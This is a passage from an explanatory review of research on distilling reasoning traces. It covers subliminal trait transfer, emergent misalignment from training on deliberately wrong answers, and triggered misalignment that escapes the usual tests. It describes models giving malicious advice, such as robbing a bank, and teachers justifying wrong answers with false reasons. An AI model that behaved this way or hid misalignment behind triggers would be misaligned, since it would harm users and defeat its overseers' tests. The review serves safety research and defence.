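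Filtering added about 48 correct diagnoses in this group and 19 in the cases without the phrase, but lost 20 in the group where the first student had cited the right diagnosis, for an overall gain of 2.4 points. Singh and colleagues selected the 74 cases in that last group because the first student had named the right disease, so any other model would tend to do worse on them. The loss of 20 therefore doesn't prove that the phrase ever helped.

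The study has other weaknesses. It trained each student only once, and its search for leaked phrases covered only variations on "ground truth is". A simple search program that returned the diagnosis of the most similarly worded training case was right 39% of the time, twice as often as the best model, so the accuracy figures are a poor measure of medical skill. The evidence for the leak is stronger, because deleting the phrase from the training data almost eliminated the leak.

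However, deleting a phrase removes only part of the teacher's advantage, because the teacher had access to the diagnosis when it labeled certain symptoms as classic signs.

### When the answer shown is a guess

In both medical studies, the teacher saw a correct answer. A developer without an answer key could show the teacher only a pseudo-label, such as an answer chosen by voting. Neither study tested pseudo-labels, but their results suggest that these would work less well than correct answers.

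Suppose the vote on the restaurant bill had settled on 96 dollars. An ordinary wrong trace leaves out the appetizer and gets the rest right. A teacher that has to justify 96 may mention the appetizer and then give a false reason to exclude it, such as that the restaurant never charges for appetizers. That false reason is closer to the made-up rules and false lemmas that harmed students in *Shape of Thought* than to an arithmetic error.

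A developer would also be most tempted to show the answer on hard problems, as Jiang and colleagues did, but a vote is least reliable on those problems. If the vote is wrong as often as it was on Chen and colleagues' uncertain problems, nearly a third of the traces written with the answer shown would justify a wrong answer.

Showing the teacher the guess also makes errors harder to detect. If the teacher solves the problem several times without the guess, disagreement among its answers shows that something may be wrong. Once it is given the guess, nearly all its traces will end in 96, so checking them against the guess will reject almost none. It seems safer to let the teacher work without the guess and to use the guess only afterwards, to choose among the finished traces. The vote can still be wrong, but the traces won't have been written to justify its result.

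### Traits that pass through harmless data

A student may also pick up traits that have nothing to do with the problems. Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A model receives the instruction that it loves cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
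2. A program discards every output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal. It names cats more often than before.

The lists contain no reference to cats, but the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains that the student starts out identical to the teacher and so has the same accidental connections between numbers and animals. Training it to write the teacher's numbers can therefore bring it closer to the teacher's preference. Most of the effect comes from a small fraction of tokens, where the teacher would have written something different without that preference.

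*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises further results from Cloud and colleagues. Students became misaligned when they trained on number lists, code or reasoning traces from a misaligned teacher. A misaligned model is, roughly, one that gives harmful or malicious responses. The training data was unrelated to the teacher's trait, and Cloud and colleagues had filtered it to remove signs of that trait. Checking whether the reasoning is correct would not detect whether it passes on the trait, because a correct solution can do so too.

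Askin and colleagues measured how much misalignment a student model picks up from a misaligned teacher's math solutions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful medical or sports advice to make the teachers, and used the original model as the student. The original model gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time. Training the student on the teachers' answers to varied harmless requests raised its rate to 57.6%. Training it on their solutions to MATH problems instead raised the rate to only 25.6%, even though each pass through the data included more than six times as many examples.

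Training on mathematics closed about a quarter of the gap between the original model and the teachers, compared with two thirds for the varied requests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, so some of the increase may come from the fine-tuning itself.

On-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, did not prevent the transfer. With a separate, misaligned teacher, students reached 67.2% on the varied requests and 24.5% on MATH problems. In the self-distillation methods described earlier, the teacher is a copy of the student, so it has no trait from another model to pass on.

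Nief and colleagues found that the animal experiment depends heavily on the training method. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains only a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices are thin: $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The constant $\alpha$ is fixed, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named wolves in 8.9% of its responses before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, this rose to 20.8% with rank 8 and 50.4% with rank 32, but only 22.0% with rank 256. The effect disappeared when all of the model's parameters were trained without LoRA.

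The effect also weakened or disappeared when the test used a different system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The wolf students had trained with a prompt telling them that they were Qwen. The wolf figure never exceeded 13.1% when the test prompt was empty, or 19.9% when it named ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for traits to spread. But their experiments concern favourite animals and number lists, and Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so it isn't clear how much misalignment would pass through reasoning traces with full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

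The teachers and students in these experiments started from the same model, so the results are only indirect evidence about ordinary distillation between different models, such as from DeepSeek-R1 to a Qwen model. They apply more directly to a developer who fine-tunes a model, later discovers that it has become misaligned, and wants to reuse its mathematics traces to train a fresh copy. Correct answers would not be enough to show that those traces are safe.

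### Training on deliberately wrong answers

The wrong answers themselves pose a more visible danger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance, science and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any of these fields made it misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. For example, when someone asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on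 wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's internal activity and found a pattern that is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. They called it the toxic persona. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced malicious responses, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. They propose that a model can fit deliberately bad answers by playing a character who would give them, and that this character then behaves badly on other questions too.

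The share of wrong data needed to cause misalignment varies widely. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong and when 75% of the code solutions were insecure. The toxic persona became more active with as little as 5% wrong data, before the test detected any misbehaviour.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on similar mixtures in four fields. In their results, noticeable misalignment appeared in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and not at all in code. They warn in their conclusion that 10% to 25% can be enough, but their results don't support this.

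A single threshold may not exist, because some examples have more influence than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the bad examples led to misaligned responses up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% led to them only 20% of the time.

### Do ordinary mistakes have the same effect?

All of these wrong answers were deliberate. When a teacher model miscalculates a tip, the error is unintended, and a student trained on such errors may not learn a bad character from them. The best available evidence on unintended errors comes from an appendix by Wang and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on mistakes that people had made naturally, including 5,039 low-quality answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 functions with security flaws from real software.

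Some of the resulting models gave misaligned responses, but these models also produced garbled text. Among models with less than 5% incoherent responses, misalignment was below 1%. Training on good human data had a similar effect to training on bad human data, and the toxic persona was not very active after either. The researchers therefore think this is a different phenomenon, perhaps caused by training a model on text unlike its own.

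This supports a distinction between deliberate and ordinary errors, but the difference could also come from who made them, since a model wrote the deliberately wrong answers and people made the ordinary mistakes. A teacher model's wrong traces fit neither group, because a model writes them while trying to be right. The experiments that trained students entirely on such traces measured test scores, not how the students respond to questions about money or power.

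Some traces are harder to classify. If a developer shows the teacher a wrong guess and asks for a justification, the teacher may recognise the error and defend it anyway. The resulting text could be much closer to the deliberately wrong answers, as could solutions that a developer requests as examples of bad reasoning. Developers have good reason to keep both out of a student's training set, even if they make up a small share of the traces.

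The size of the student also seems to matter. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with two training runs for most comparisons. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two open models became misaligned in both runs. They had 235 and 671 billion parameters, far more than most students trained on reasoning traces. Harmful advice may affect smaller models more easily than insecure code does. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned responses 40% of the time and almost always remained coherent.

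A misalignment rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that training on wrong answers caused the misbehaviour. *Position* (2026), a critique of evidence in this field, reports an experiment that trained models on harmless but unusual preferences. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent responses counted as misaligned under the usual kind of test. Earlier work had reported about 4% for a model trained on insecure code.

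### Preventing and detecting the damage

When misalignment does occur, it often comes late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the models every few steps and looked for the last version without a significant effect. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that version had already learned at least 90% of the programming task. Stopping earlier could therefore avoid most of the problem if the developer tests for misalignment during training.

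A little good data can also reverse the effect, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to retrain a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%.

But the usual tests can miss misbehaviour that depends on a prompt's wording. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports on GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 25.0%. That rate was still 22.3% with 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with only 5%.

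The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to someone who was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Later training on harmless data can also leave misalignment that appears only with a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, and the models still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code.

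Developers who mix suspect traces with good ones should also test the student with prompts that share the suspect traces' format and subject. For a student trained on mathematics, they could phrase a request for advice about money or health as a word problem.
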